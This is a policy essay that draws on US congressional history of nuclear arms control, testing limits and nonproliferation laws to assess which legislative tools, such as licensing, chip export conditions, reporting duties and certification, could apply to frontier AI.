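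Nitze had resigned from the American negotiating team in 1974. Two years later he helped found the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of former officials, academics, and business and union leaders who thought Washington was underestimating the Soviet Union. He argued that the Soviet Union's larger missiles would soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, and that SALT II would not prevent this. His papers were full of calculations that senators could use in hearings. General Edward Rowny, who had represented the military chiefs at the talks, retired in June 1979 to oppose the treaty, with knowledge of the negotiations that was only days old.

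The serving Joint Chiefs of Staff supported SALT II as a modest but useful step. Carter still felt he had to promise higher defence spending to win over doubtful senators, so the critics gained a concession before any vote. Carter shelved the treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so it is impossible to know whether the critics would have defeated it.

The committee's greatest influence came after its members returned to office. More than 30 of them joined the administration of Reagan, who had been on the committee's board. Nitze became an arms negotiator again. In 1982 he and his Soviet counterpart worked out a compromise on missiles in Europe, but both governments rejected it.

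Prominent retired officials took opposing sides in the 1999 fight over the nuclear test ban treaty. Six former defence secretaries, among them Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and James Schlesinger, wrote to Senate leaders against it, arguing that without tests the United States would gradually lose confidence that its warheads worked. Four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including Colin Powell, had endorsed the treaty. Senators could therefore cite a distinguished retired official for either vote. All but four Republicans voted no, so party was a much better guide to a senator's vote than any endorsement.

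Clinton then asked one of those four chairmen, John Shalikashvili, to study the senators' objections. Shalikashvili had staff and access to secret information, and he met with senators. His January 2001 report recommended approving the treaty, with a joint review by the government and the Senate every ten years. The 2007 article proposed something similar. Shultz argued in 2009 that Republicans might have been right to vote against the treaty ten years earlier but would now be right to vote for it. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

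Two other treaties are evidence for the opposite. Schlesinger, Rumsfeld and Caspar Weinberger, another former defence secretary, testified against the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and the Senate approved it that month. In December 2010 five Republican former secretaries of state, including Kissinger, Shultz and Powell, publicly backed New START. The Senate approved it by 71 to 26, with thirteen Republicans voting in favour.

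Opponents therefore won clearly in 1999, may have won in 1979, and lost in 1997 and 2010. Four cases are too few to show that retired officials are especially good at blocking treaties. The two-thirds rule explains much of the apparent difference, since opponents of a treaty need only about half as many senators as its supporters do. Even if retired officials had equal influence on each side, they would look more successful as opponents.

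In all four cases a president had already signed a treaty and wanted it approved. The former ministers who wrote to Burnham were trying to get a reluctant government to start something, which is harder. The 2007 article is the closest nuclear parallel, and its authors made the most progress after the country elected a president who shared their goal.

### Do endorsements change public opinion?

Retired officials might have an indirect effect if voters trust them and politicians follow the voters. The political scientists James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver tested part of this in *Listening to the Generals* (2013). They asked several thousand Americans about possible military operations abroad. Some, chosen at random, first read that senior military leaders supported the operation, and others read that the leaders opposed it. Support fell by about seven percentage points among those who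 read that the leaders were opposed, and rose by about three among those who read that they were in favour. Their *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018), which drew on nearly 12,000 interviews, also found that opposition changed people's views more than support did.

This only loosely fits the idea that retirees are better at blocking. The experiments described the views of senior military leaders without testing retired ones, and they concerned sending troops abroad, where people might reasonably think that generals know best. A general's view of a compute cap might carry less weight, and a former environment minister's signature even less.

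The same researchers ran a separate experiment during the 2012 presidential election. Telling people that most veterans and members of the military backed Obama increased his support among independent voters. The equivalent claim had little effect for Mitt Romney, perhaps because people already assumed that the military preferred the Republican. That would also help explain why Kissinger's name on an article about abolition attracted so much attention, and it suggests that campaigners for AI limits would gain more from a former official whom people expect to oppose them.

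A shift of three to seven points could matter on a closely divided question, but it would matter less for AI rules, which most voters in Britain and the United States already tell pollsters they want. People in these experiments also answered immediately after reading one claim and no opposing argument, whereas senators in 1999 heard from retired officials on both sides.

None of the experiments measured the effect on legislators. A senator has expert staff, must consider party leaders and donors, and may already know the retired general personally. Legislators might use an endorsement mainly to defend a vote they had decided on for other reasons. The endorsement could then help hold a majority together without creating one.

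## The nuclear freeze and the 1992 limit on nuclear testing

Unlike retired ministers and generals, serving members of Congress vote on the money a government needs to carry out its policies. In 1983 the House of Representatives backed a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons despite President Reagan's opposition, but no binding limit followed. In 1992 Congress restricted nuclear testing despite President George H. W. Bush's opposition, and American test explosions stopped. Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican who had seen Hiroshima a month after the bombing, co-sponsored the 1992 limit and an earlier Senate version of the freeze.

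### What the freeze asked for

The freeze campaign began outside Congress. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and local groups took the proposal to town meetings and voters. By 1982 over a million people had endorsed it in local and state referendums, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*. That November more than 30 per cent of the electorate had the chance to vote on a freeze, and about 60 per cent of those who voted were in favour. Of the nine states that voted on it, only Arizona rejected it.

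The ballot measures could not change national policy, but politicians noticed them. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that supported arms control, thought legislators who opposed the freeze might suffer "electoral punishment", as opponents of the anti-abortion movement had.

Hatfield and the Democrat Edward Kennedy introduced their resolution in the Senate on 10 March 1982, and Edward Markey and Silvio Conte introduced the same text in the House. The resolution called on the two superpowers to decide "when and how to achieve" a mutual and verifiable freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear warheads and the missiles and aircraft that carry them (National Academies). It gave no date for the freeze, and the United States would not have to stop unless the Soviet Union did.

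Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution for a freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. Senators could support it and tell voters they wanted a freeze, while Reagan kept building new weapons until the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on reductions.

In June 1982 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution 26 to 9, with seven Republicans in favour. Reagan objected that a freeze would lock in Soviet military superiority, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. In August the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace the committee's text with one much closer to the Jackson-Warner version. Democrats gained 26 House seats that November, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution 278 to 149.

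Supporters had made some concessions by then. The 1983 version exempted submarines (Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Just before the final vote, Reagan's allies added a clause that would end any freeze if reductions did not follow within a set time (NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*). This let members who mainly wanted Reagan's reductions vote for the freeze fairly comfortably, so the 278 votes overstate support for the original idea.

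The Republican Senate did not take up the House's resolution. Kennedy forced a vote on 31 October by offering the freeze as an amendment to a bill Congress had to pass to raise the limit on government borrowing. The Senate voted 58 to 40 to table the amendment, which killed it without a direct vote. Tabling takes a simple majority, so the 60-vote rule was not the obstacle.

### Why the House vote could not bind Reagan

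The House had passed a joint resolution, which must go through the same steps as a bill to become law. Reagan said he could not "responsibly support" the text and would almost certainly have vetoed it. By the House's figures, supporters were seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

Reagan could have gone on building weapons even if the freeze resolution had become law. It set aims for arms talks, and presidents usually treat such instructions as advice. The freeze would have started only once the Soviet Union agreed to it, and the resolution did not cut off money for any warhead or missile in the meantime.

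Less than three weeks after backing the freeze, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a large new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. At least 80 members must have voted for both. Some may have believed the missile would help American negotiators, but the freeze resolution had no legal force, so voting for it also let them please freeze supporters at home without giving up a weapon.

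### Symbolic failure or useful pressure?

On one reading, the freeze campaign achieved almost nothing. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union stopped building nuclear weapons, the Senate refused to back a freeze, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who had endorsed one.

Others credit the campaign with bringing the Reagan administration to arms talks. The Congressional Research Service (1982) wrote that the administration's delay in proposing limits on long-range weapons "left a void" that freeze supporters tried to fill. Reagan announced his proposal in May 1982, two months after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, and talks began at the end of June. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argued in 1998 that the movement helped push Reagan into those talks.

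The dates fit Knopf's argument, but Reagan was not refusing to negotiate. He had opened separate talks on missiles in Europe in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress. The campaign probably made him start the second set of talks sooner, but it didn't produce an agreement, because Soviet negotiators walked out in late 1983. The first treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles came in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

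There is better evidence that the MX votes influenced Reagan's position. In 1983 a group of moderate Democrats, including the congressmen Les Aspin and Al Gore, offered to support the missile if Reagan became more flexible in the arms talks, and he revised his proposals twice that year. The freeze movement had made it politically harder for Democrats to vote for the MX, which presumably helped them ask for something in return, but Reagan bargained with them because he needed their votes to fund the missile.

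### The power of the purse

The US Constitution forbids the government to take money from the Treasury unless Congress has appropriated it by law. This gives Congress a power over government activities known as the power of the purse. Congress can leave an activity out of the budget, or it can fund a department but forbid it to spend any of the money on a particular activity, usually with the words "none of the funds". The 1992 Act that limited nuclear tests, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 102-377* (1992), used those words in a separate section to stop agencies paying outside groups to take part in regulatory hearings.

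The president can veto a spending restriction only by vetoing the whole bill, including money the president wants, because the Constitution does not let a president strike out one section and sign the rest.

Officials sometimes try to get round such restrictions. After Congress cut off military aid to rebels in Nicaragua in the 1980s, members of Reagan's staff secretly financed them, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. Congress can also find it harder to make a president spend money than to stop him spending it. Freking and Cooper, in *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending*, reported in September 2026 that Trump was cancelling money Congress had approved. Funding limits also apply only to publicly funded work, which leaves out most commercial AI.

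### Limits on anti-satellite tests

In the mid-1980s, Congress used its control of funding to stop tests of an American anti-satellite weapon, a missile that an F-15 fighter launched at objects in orbit. Its first limit was weak, since it allowed a test once Reagan certified to Congress that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate the strictest limits on such weapons consistent with its security. He did so on 20 August 1985 (White House, 1985), and the next month the Air Force destroyed an old American satellite.

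In June 1985 the House voted 229 to 193 to amend a defence bill to ban tests against objects in space (Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Satellite Space Test Ban Voted by House* (1985)). The ban would have lasted as long as the Soviet Union, which had not tested since June 1982, also held off. A month earlier the Senate had rejected a similar moratorium by 50 votes to 35, and its own version would have let Reagan test after another certification.

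The House nonetheless got its ban in December, when Congress included it in a catch-all spending bill for the year. A determined majority in one chamber could win a limit that the other had recently voted down, because the two had to agree on a bill to keep the government running.

The ban covered only tests against objects in space, so the Air Force planned to aim the missile at the heat of a star instead, Peace Magazine reported. It carried out two such tests in 1986. These tests were a poor substitute for hitting a satellite. In March of that year, the White House complained that many of the programme's problems came from Congress's ban, but admitted that it was also worried about costs and technical faults.

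Congress kept renewing the temporary ban on anti-satellite tests in space, and the administration gave up the programme and requested no money for it in its 1989 budget. The House then rejected a permanent ban by 205 to 197 (Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*). The temporary ban had helped end the programme, though supporters never had the votes for a permanent one.

### The votes of 1992

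The House had regularly voted for limits on nuclear testing in the 1980s, but supporters had never won a majority in the Senate. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, but Reagan did not stop American ones. The Soviets resumed testing in 1987. Two years later an underground test in Kazakhstan released radioactive gas, and public anger there forced the main Soviet test site to close.

Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union broke up. Boris Yeltsin continued it in Russia, and France suspended its tests in April 1992. Mike Kopetski, the Oregon Democrat who led the effort in the House, said the Soviet collapse had "really forced the deciding votes".

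In June 1992 the House voted by 237 to 167 for a one-year halt to nuclear testing. On 3 August Hatfield and two Democrats, James Exon and the majority leader, George Mitchell, offered their own version as an amendment to an energy and water funding bill. The Senate passed it by 68 to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*, the surprisingly large majority came after Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said he would vote for it despite some misgivings.

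The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment became section 507 of the Act. It barred spending on any nuclear test that broke its terms, which covered three periods:

| Period | Underground tests allowed |
|---|---|
| October 1992 to June 1993 | None |
| July 1993 to September 1996 | At most 15, and no more than 5 in any reporting period of about a year |
| After 30 September 1996 | None, unless another country tested after that date |

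During the middle period, the president also had to send Congress a report each year and wait 90 days before testing. The tests had to involve warheads with specified safety features, except for two tests in each reporting period. The president could use one to check a weapon's reliability, after certifying that this was vital to national security, and could let Britain, which tested its weapons in Nevada, conduct the other. Congress could reject a report only by a joint resolution, which the president could veto, so the fixed ceilings restrained testing more than the right to object did.

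The exception for foreign tests was a concession to the White House. Thomas Graham, a government lawyer who later ran the American arms control agency for a time, recalled that earlier drafts lifted the ban only if Russia tested. At the White House's request, the sponsors widened the wording to cover any country, and officials there hoped that a Chinese test would give them an excuse to resume testing (Graham (2021), in *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and the Origin of the Moratorium*).

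### Why Bush signed

Bush's administration wanted at least six tests a year, and his defence secretary, Dick Cheney, called the amendment "irresponsible". The White House had threatened a veto. On 24 September the House accepted the final version by 224 votes to 151, 26 short of the two-thirds needed to override one. Bush could probably have blocked the limits with a veto if no votes had changed.

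But the bill also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The House had voted in June to cancel the project, but the Senate had saved it. A senior Republican told the Los Angeles Times that vetoing the collider money would have been politically impossible just before an election in which Bush needed Texas (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Passes Nuclear Weapons Test Ban; Bush Likely to Sign Bill*).

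This explanation came from one anonymous source, but Bush's behaviour fits it. He signed the bill on 2 October and opened his remarks by welcoming the collider's staff. In a separate *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he praised the project, called the testing section "highly objectionable" and promised to seek a new law. He raised constitutional objections to two other sections but attacked the testing limits only as bad policy. A month later he lost the election, and Congress cancelled the collider in 1993.

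### Clinton and the 15 tests

The nine-month halt ended in mid-1993, so President Clinton had to decide whether to use the 15 permitted tests. Graham, by then acting director of the arms control agency, argued against resuming, but he says nearly every agency wanted to test. Les Aspin, now defence secretary, and the secretary of state said that Congress had agreed to 15 tests and the government should carry them out.

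The conditions in section 507 weakened their case. The military did not want to buy the safety features that most of the tests were supposed to check. The Navy, for example, had refused a safer explosive that could make its warheads heavier and shorten the range of its missiles. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, who oversaw the weapons laboratories, surprised her staff by asking for time to study the question before approving the tests.

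The physicist Frank von Hippel argued against the tests at a meeting O'Leary called. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), he recalled one laboratory director suggesting that the laboratories could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as for testing. O'Leary concluded that the country did not need the tests. Graham and von Hippel both wanted testing to end, so they may understate the case for resuming it, but they agree that O'Leary's decision was crucial.

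Clinton extended the testing halt on 3 July 1993. His officials set a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, part of which paid for the computers and experiments that would replace test explosions. This funding won over some of the halt's strongest opponents by protecting their budgets.

Clinton had warned that he would prepare to test again if another country did, and China tested that October. Graham describes a cabinet-level meeting shortly before the test, which officials already knew was coming. Aspin asked why people in Beijing should decide American policy, and the others agreed to continue the moratorium. The United States signed the nuclear test ban treaty on 24 September 1996, six days before the 1992 law's permanent ban took effect.

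That ban lasted about 20 months. It ended under the exception when India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998, and the Senate rejected the treaty the following year. The halt in testing has been voluntary since then, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains, and no president had resumed test explosions by December 2025. The temporary law gave the laboratories time to develop another way of checking weapons, so later presidents had much less reason to test.

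Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Markey, now a senator, introduced a bill to deny him funding for the tests. Representative Dina Titus of Nevada said that the annual defence act passed that December contained parts of her bill to block new tests, but The Washington Times (2025) reported that the act would permit underground tests. In April 2026, Titus was still asking for a ban on explosive tests (Titus, 2026, *Statement of the Honorable Dina Titus*), which suggests that the act did not ban them completely.

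### What the freeze lacked

The anti-satellite and testing limits both stopped work that depended on public money. The weapons the freeze was meant to stop also depended on public money, but the freeze's sponsors asked for negotiations instead of cutting off the funding. A cut-off would have been binding, but judging by the MX vote, it would probably have lost in the House.

Both successful limits were part of bills that the president had strong reasons to sign. Kennedy had tried the same tactic by attaching the freeze to the borrowing bill, but it failed because the Senate did not want the freeze and the House had not made it a condition of passing the bill. The House got its anti-satellite ban past a similarly reluctant Senate by insisting on it in the final bargaining.

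In 1985 and 1992 Congress also voted to halt weapons tests that the Soviet Union or Russia had already stopped, and the United States could resume if the other side did. That reassured members who would never have voted for a one-sided halt. By contrast, Soviet factories were still producing missiles in 1983, and a freeze would have needed a treaty covering both entire arsenals. Inspectors would also have struggled to check what was happening inside weapons factories, whereas other countries can detect an underground nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground.

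The armed forces could cope with both limits more easily than with a freeze. The Navy did not want the new safety features, and the anti-satellite weapon was expensive and had technical problems. A freeze would have stopped the new missiles, submarine weapons and bombers central to Reagan's defence policy, so he had much more reason to fight it.

The end of the Cold War helps to explain why the Senate voted for limits on nuclear testing in 1992 after refusing for years. It does not explain the ban on anti-satellite tests, which Congress passed in 1985, when relations with Moscow were still poor. In 1986 Soviet testing had stopped, and the House added a limit on American nuclear tests to a defence bill, so most of these conditions were in place. House Democrats dropped the limit that October, because Reagan was about to meet Gorbachev in Iceland and argued that Congress should not weaken his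 negotiating position.

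## Nonproliferation laws, threat-reduction funding and how far the comparison holds

The 1992 limit on nuclear tests restrained the American government, but Congress has more often written lasting laws about other countries' weapons. From 1976 it made American aid and nuclear exports depend on how foreign governments behaved, and in 1991 it offered money to help the Soviet Union and its successors dismantle weapons. Presidents softened most of the limits.

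### Cutting off aid

In 1976 Congress adopted an amendment by Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, that ended most American aid to any country that traded in uranium enrichment technology without international inspection. Enrichment concentrates the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or, if it runs longer, material for a bomb.

The amendment became law as part of a military aid bill. President Gerald Ford had vetoed an earlier version that May. In his message, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Veto—S. 2662* (1976), he objected to a $9 billion annual ceiling on arms sales and to clauses that let Congress cancel sales by a resolution he could not veto. The replacement passed the Senate 62 to 18 and the House 258 to 146, and Ford signed it. According to Voteview's *Key Vote 94th Congress > House > Vote 930*, the ceiling had become a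 non-binding statement that sales should stay at current levels. This concession probably helped the bill become law.

The Symington amendment also let the president continue aid to a country that broke the rule if he certified that cutting it off would harm vital American interests and that he had reliable assurances the country would not develop nuclear weapons.

A second amendment, by the Ohio Democrat John Glenn, followed in 1977. It cut off aid to countries that set off a nuclear explosion, apart from the five that had tested a weapon before 1967. Congress made it much tougher in 1994, with a change the Senate had approved by unanimous voice votes. According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), the president had to end most aid, all arms sales and government credit to a country that set off an explosion, oppose World Bank loans to it, and stop American banks from lending to its government.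 He could delay the penalties once, for 30 days of a congressional session, but could not waive them without a new law.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. Nobody had used the law before, and the threat of sanctions had not stopped either country.

Congress then began to undo the sanctions, although India and Pakistan kept their nuclear weapons and still have them. The sanctions threatened the credit that helped Pakistan buy American wheat, and by mid-July Congress had exempted farm exports. In October it let Clinton waive some of the other penalties for a year, and a year later it removed the time limit. According to the Carnegie Endowment, President George W. Bush waived the remaining nuclear sanctions on Pakistan on national security grounds on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York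 and Washington.

### How presidents kept aid flowing to Pakistan

A waiver lets the president set aside a legal limit by declaring that another interest matters more, even while admitting that a country broke the rules. A certification is a formal statement that a condition has been met, so the president has to claim that the country followed the rules.

Jimmy Carter suspended most aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after intelligence that it was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American help to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress let Ronald Reagan waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan until 1987. The amendment remained law, and Hathaway (2000) notes in *Confrontation and Retreat* that aid between 1982 and 1990 was possible only through waivers.

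The evidence against Pakistan kept growing. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes a secret 1982 meeting between Vernon Walters, a former deputy head of the CIA, and Pakistan's dictator, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq. Walters told Zia that Pakistani agents were ordering bomb components abroad. Zia conceded that the information "must be true" and then denied everything. That December, Secretary of State George Shultz told Reagan there was "overwhelming evidence" that Zia was breaking his assurances.

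Glenn and Alan Cranston, a California Democrat, proposed a stricter test that would stop aid unless the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear weapon nor was developing one. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted their text in spring 1984, but days later narrowly voted to replace it with a milder one from three Republicans, including Larry Pressler of South Dakota. The White House backed the milder text, and Reagan signed it into law in August 1985.

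The Pressler amendment required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. A country can be very close to a bomb without possessing one, so Reagan could still make the certification while Pakistan enriched uranium. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the wording was meant to let aid continue, which fits the White House's support for the amendment.

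In June 1986 the head of the American arms control agency, Kenneth Adelman, wrote that Zia "has lied to us again". Four months later Reagan (1986) certified Pakistan in a single sentence in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act*. In July 1987 customs officers arrested a man trying to buy supplies for Pakistan's enrichment plant, and Reagan certified Pakistan again.

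Congress could not force Reagan to enforce nonproliferation law, but it had one good source of leverage left. Its Symington waiver had an end date, so he had to ask Congress to renew it. Members let the waiver expire in 1987, which briefly halted new aid, and then renewed it for two and a half years instead of the six Reagan wanted.

President George H. W. Bush certified Pakistan in October 1989, although officials knew it had probably crossed some of the lines earlier administrations had drawn. In 1990 he could no longer do so, and aid stopped. Five years later, Pressler told the Senate that 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had ordered were still undelivered (Congressional Record, 1995).

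The Pressler amendment finally worked as written, partly because it depended on a fact that intelligence agencies could assess and at first had no waiver of its own. But Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in 1989, so the United States had much less to lose by cutting off aid to Pakistan. If the war had gone on, Bush might well have certified Pakistan a second time. By 1990, despite the law, Pakistan was able to build a bomb.

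### A licence test for nuclear exports

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 passed the House by 411 votes to none and the Senate by 88 to 3, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > House > Vote 560*. Carter welcomed the law when he signed it.

The Act set conditions for exporting reactors and nuclear fuel. The strictest required customers without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors, including sites that used no American equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, judged each licence. Senators disagreed about how much this should burden exporters. The Republican Pete Domenici wanted to let the commission carry out a full review only once every five years, and the Senate set his amendment aside by 56 votes to 36 (Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 665*).

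In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 8638 Into Law*, Carter (1978) objected, as Ford had in 1976, to Congress giving itself the power to overturn some export decisions by a resolution of both chambers that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that such vetoes by Congress were unconstitutional. Congress can still block an export, but only by a measure that goes to the president, who can veto it. The AI Overwatch Act's 30-day period for Congress to block chip licences would therefore be a weaker check than it sounds.

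The Act's main test came in 1980, when India wanted uranium for its power station at Tarapur. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and refused to open all its nuclear sites to inspection. The commission unanimously refused the export licence, and Carter overrode it. The House voted 298 to 98 to block the shipment, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 to 46. Both chambers had to agree to block it, so the uranium went to India.

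France took over as Tarapur's supplier in 1982. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (1978)* describes the danger that buyers will turn to less careful sellers if one country sets strict terms alone. But in 1992 the other main nuclear exporting countries also adopted the rule that customers must open all their sites to inspection. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War probably persuaded them more than the American example did, but American exporters had by then worked under the rule for over a decade.

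### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In August 1991 Communist hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the Soviet Union was falling apart, with thousands of nuclear weapons spread across several republics. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Les Aspin, then a congressman, proposed spending $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the Soviet Union. They withdrew the plan in November because members did not want to defend foreign aid during a recession.

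Nunn tried again, joining Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, to propose a narrower plan for securing and destroying weapons. They brought in experts to brief colleagues, and NTI (2012), the organisation that Nunn later founded, says senators "who disliked the politics were won over on the substance". Officials from the Soviet weapons complex had also come to Washington to ask for help. The Senate voted 86 to 8 for the new plan within weeks of the first one's collapse.

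The final law let the government spend $400 million. It was attached as an amendment to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, so it did not have to pass Congress as a separate bill. Bush had already proposed cooperating with Moscow on dismantling warheads, and he signed the law in December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. The law allowed but did not require him to run a programme, and his administration spent little of the money in the first year.

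Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996, partly because of the money and partly because they wanted security promises and good relations with the West. Over two decades, the Nunn-Lugar programme helped to deactivate more than 7,500 warheads. Critics, including the Cato Institute in *Nunn-Lugar Act*, considered much of the spending wasteful. Russia let the original agreement lapse in 2013.

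Nunn-Lugar also had a certification requirement, but this one held up new projects for months in 2002. George W. Bush's administration would not certify that Russia was committed to its arms control agreements, because of doubts about chemical and biological weapons, and the projects stalled until Congress added a waiver. A strict condition can therefore stop a programme that both Congress and the president want.

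### Is nuclear weapons policy a fair comparison for AI?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that researchers often use the comparison to borrow concepts or to identify policies that would fail, and that neither use requires the two technologies to be alike. This is a good defence of the scholarship, but a legislator who wants to copy a nuclear law also needs to know whether it depended on conditions that AI does not share.

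The most obvious difference is who pays. Only governments tested nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop American tests by withholding money. Private companies pay for frontier training, mostly from revenue and investment, so a ban on federal spending would barely slow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends nuclear arms control as a guide to military AI, because the dangers are of similar scale and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. Those are reasons to study arms control, but they do not give Congress control over the funding for frontier training.

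Nuclear testing also had no industry behind it as powerful as the AI companies. The weapons laboratories and the armed forces argued for tests, but they were publicly funded, so Clinton could reassure them with guaranteed budgets. He could not have reassured AI companies that way. Reactor manufacturers are a closer match, because they wanted easy exports and the 1978 Act passed anyway. But the Act restricted only some of their foreign sales, and when sanctions threatened wheat farmers twenty years later, Congress relaxed them within weeks.

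Cold War arms control mostly limited two governments that already had large arsenals and could count each other's missile silos from space. AI has several competing developers in at least two countries, and nobody has yet built the system that campaigners most want to prevent. Nonproliferation law is the better comparison in this respect, because it was aimed at countries that did not yet have the bomb.

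But nonproliferation law was easy to vote for because it restricted foreigners. The 1978 Act, which 411 representatives backed, did not require the United States to give up any warheads. A compute cap or a ban on superintelligence would bind American companies first, so the lopsided votes of the 1970s are weak evidence of how Congress would vote on one. The chip measures in the defence bill, which limit what China can buy, are a closer parallel to those laws.

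AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues more broadly against the comparison, partly because AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear technology is mainly for power and weapons. This is a strong objection to treating all AI like a weapon, but a licence for only the largest training runs would leave most uses alone. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* adds that the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear work was never obvious either, and that governments had to negotiate it.

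The article also argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that suppliers can withhold. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number of chips a model needs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues the opposite. Each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Both can be right, since the article accepts that export controls gain time and Belfield accepts that better training methods would weaken his case.

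Finally, the article says that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually. It acknowledges that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead. That exception matters a great deal here because the Sobel and Sanders-Casar bills are meant to prevent superintelligence.

The best precedent in favour of the comparison is the Atomic Energy Act, which regulates private companies. The original 1946 act made nuclear technology a government monopoly, and Congress rewrote it in 1954 to let companies build and run reactors under licence. A company needs government approval to build a reactor and to operate it, whoever funds the work. Congress has thus already accepted that private firms may develop a dangerous technology only with permission.

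The 1954 Act, however, gave companies a new business, and in 1957 Congress also limited how much they would have to pay after an accident. AI companies can already train what they like, so a licence would take away some of their freedom. Congress could offer them a similar limit on liability in return, although taxpayers or victims would then bear part of the cost of a disaster.

### Which tools would work for AI

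Licensing is the nonproliferation tool that carries over best to AI, but it would need a new Act. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that no federal agency now has the power to approve frontier models, and that the Supreme Court would expect Congress to grant such a power clearly. Mark and Scher also doubt that ordinary rule-making could keep up. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days or more, and a second review another 90. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. Some steps can overlap, but companies may release several models before the rule is finished. Congress could set shorter deadlines or exempt the regulator from some steps.

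Copying the nuclear secrecy rules would be harder. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. Mark and Scher expect courts to view a similar rule for AI research as a restraint on free speech that the government could justify only by showing a direct and immediate danger.

Nuclear export conditions transfer well to chips. Belfield proposes that countries should be able to import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if they regulate frontier AI and accept international monitoring, much as the 1978 Act made customers open their nuclear sites to inspection. Compliance would be difficult to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on officials being able to see who uses a chip after its sale, spot smuggling through third countries and prevent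 remote access, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

Nonproliferation laws carry over badly to finished AI models, because anyone with a copy can make more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares this with American export controls on encryption, which failed as researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software. The government had largely dismantled those controls by 2000. Export licences can do little to control a model once its developer has put it online for anyone to download.

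Reporting duties are the easiest to copy. A law could make companies notify the government before a large training run and make data centre owners report who uses their chips. This would not stop a dangerous project, but legislators would know about it. The Pakistan case suggests that the reports should go to Congress as well as the president, because Reagan's officials knew far more than the members voting on aid and had reasons not to tell them.

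Certification can work if Congress chooses the wording and the certifier carefully. A president who wants American companies to win the AI race could certify that a model was "safe" as easily as Reagan certified Pakistan. A narrower statement, such as one that independent testers had examined the model and found no ability to copy itself to outside computers, would be harder to make falsely. Congress could also require the regulator to decide first, as it did with nuclear exports, so that a president who disagreed would have to overrule the regulator in public. Any waiver should expire after a year or two, since the end date gave Congress some influence over Reagan.

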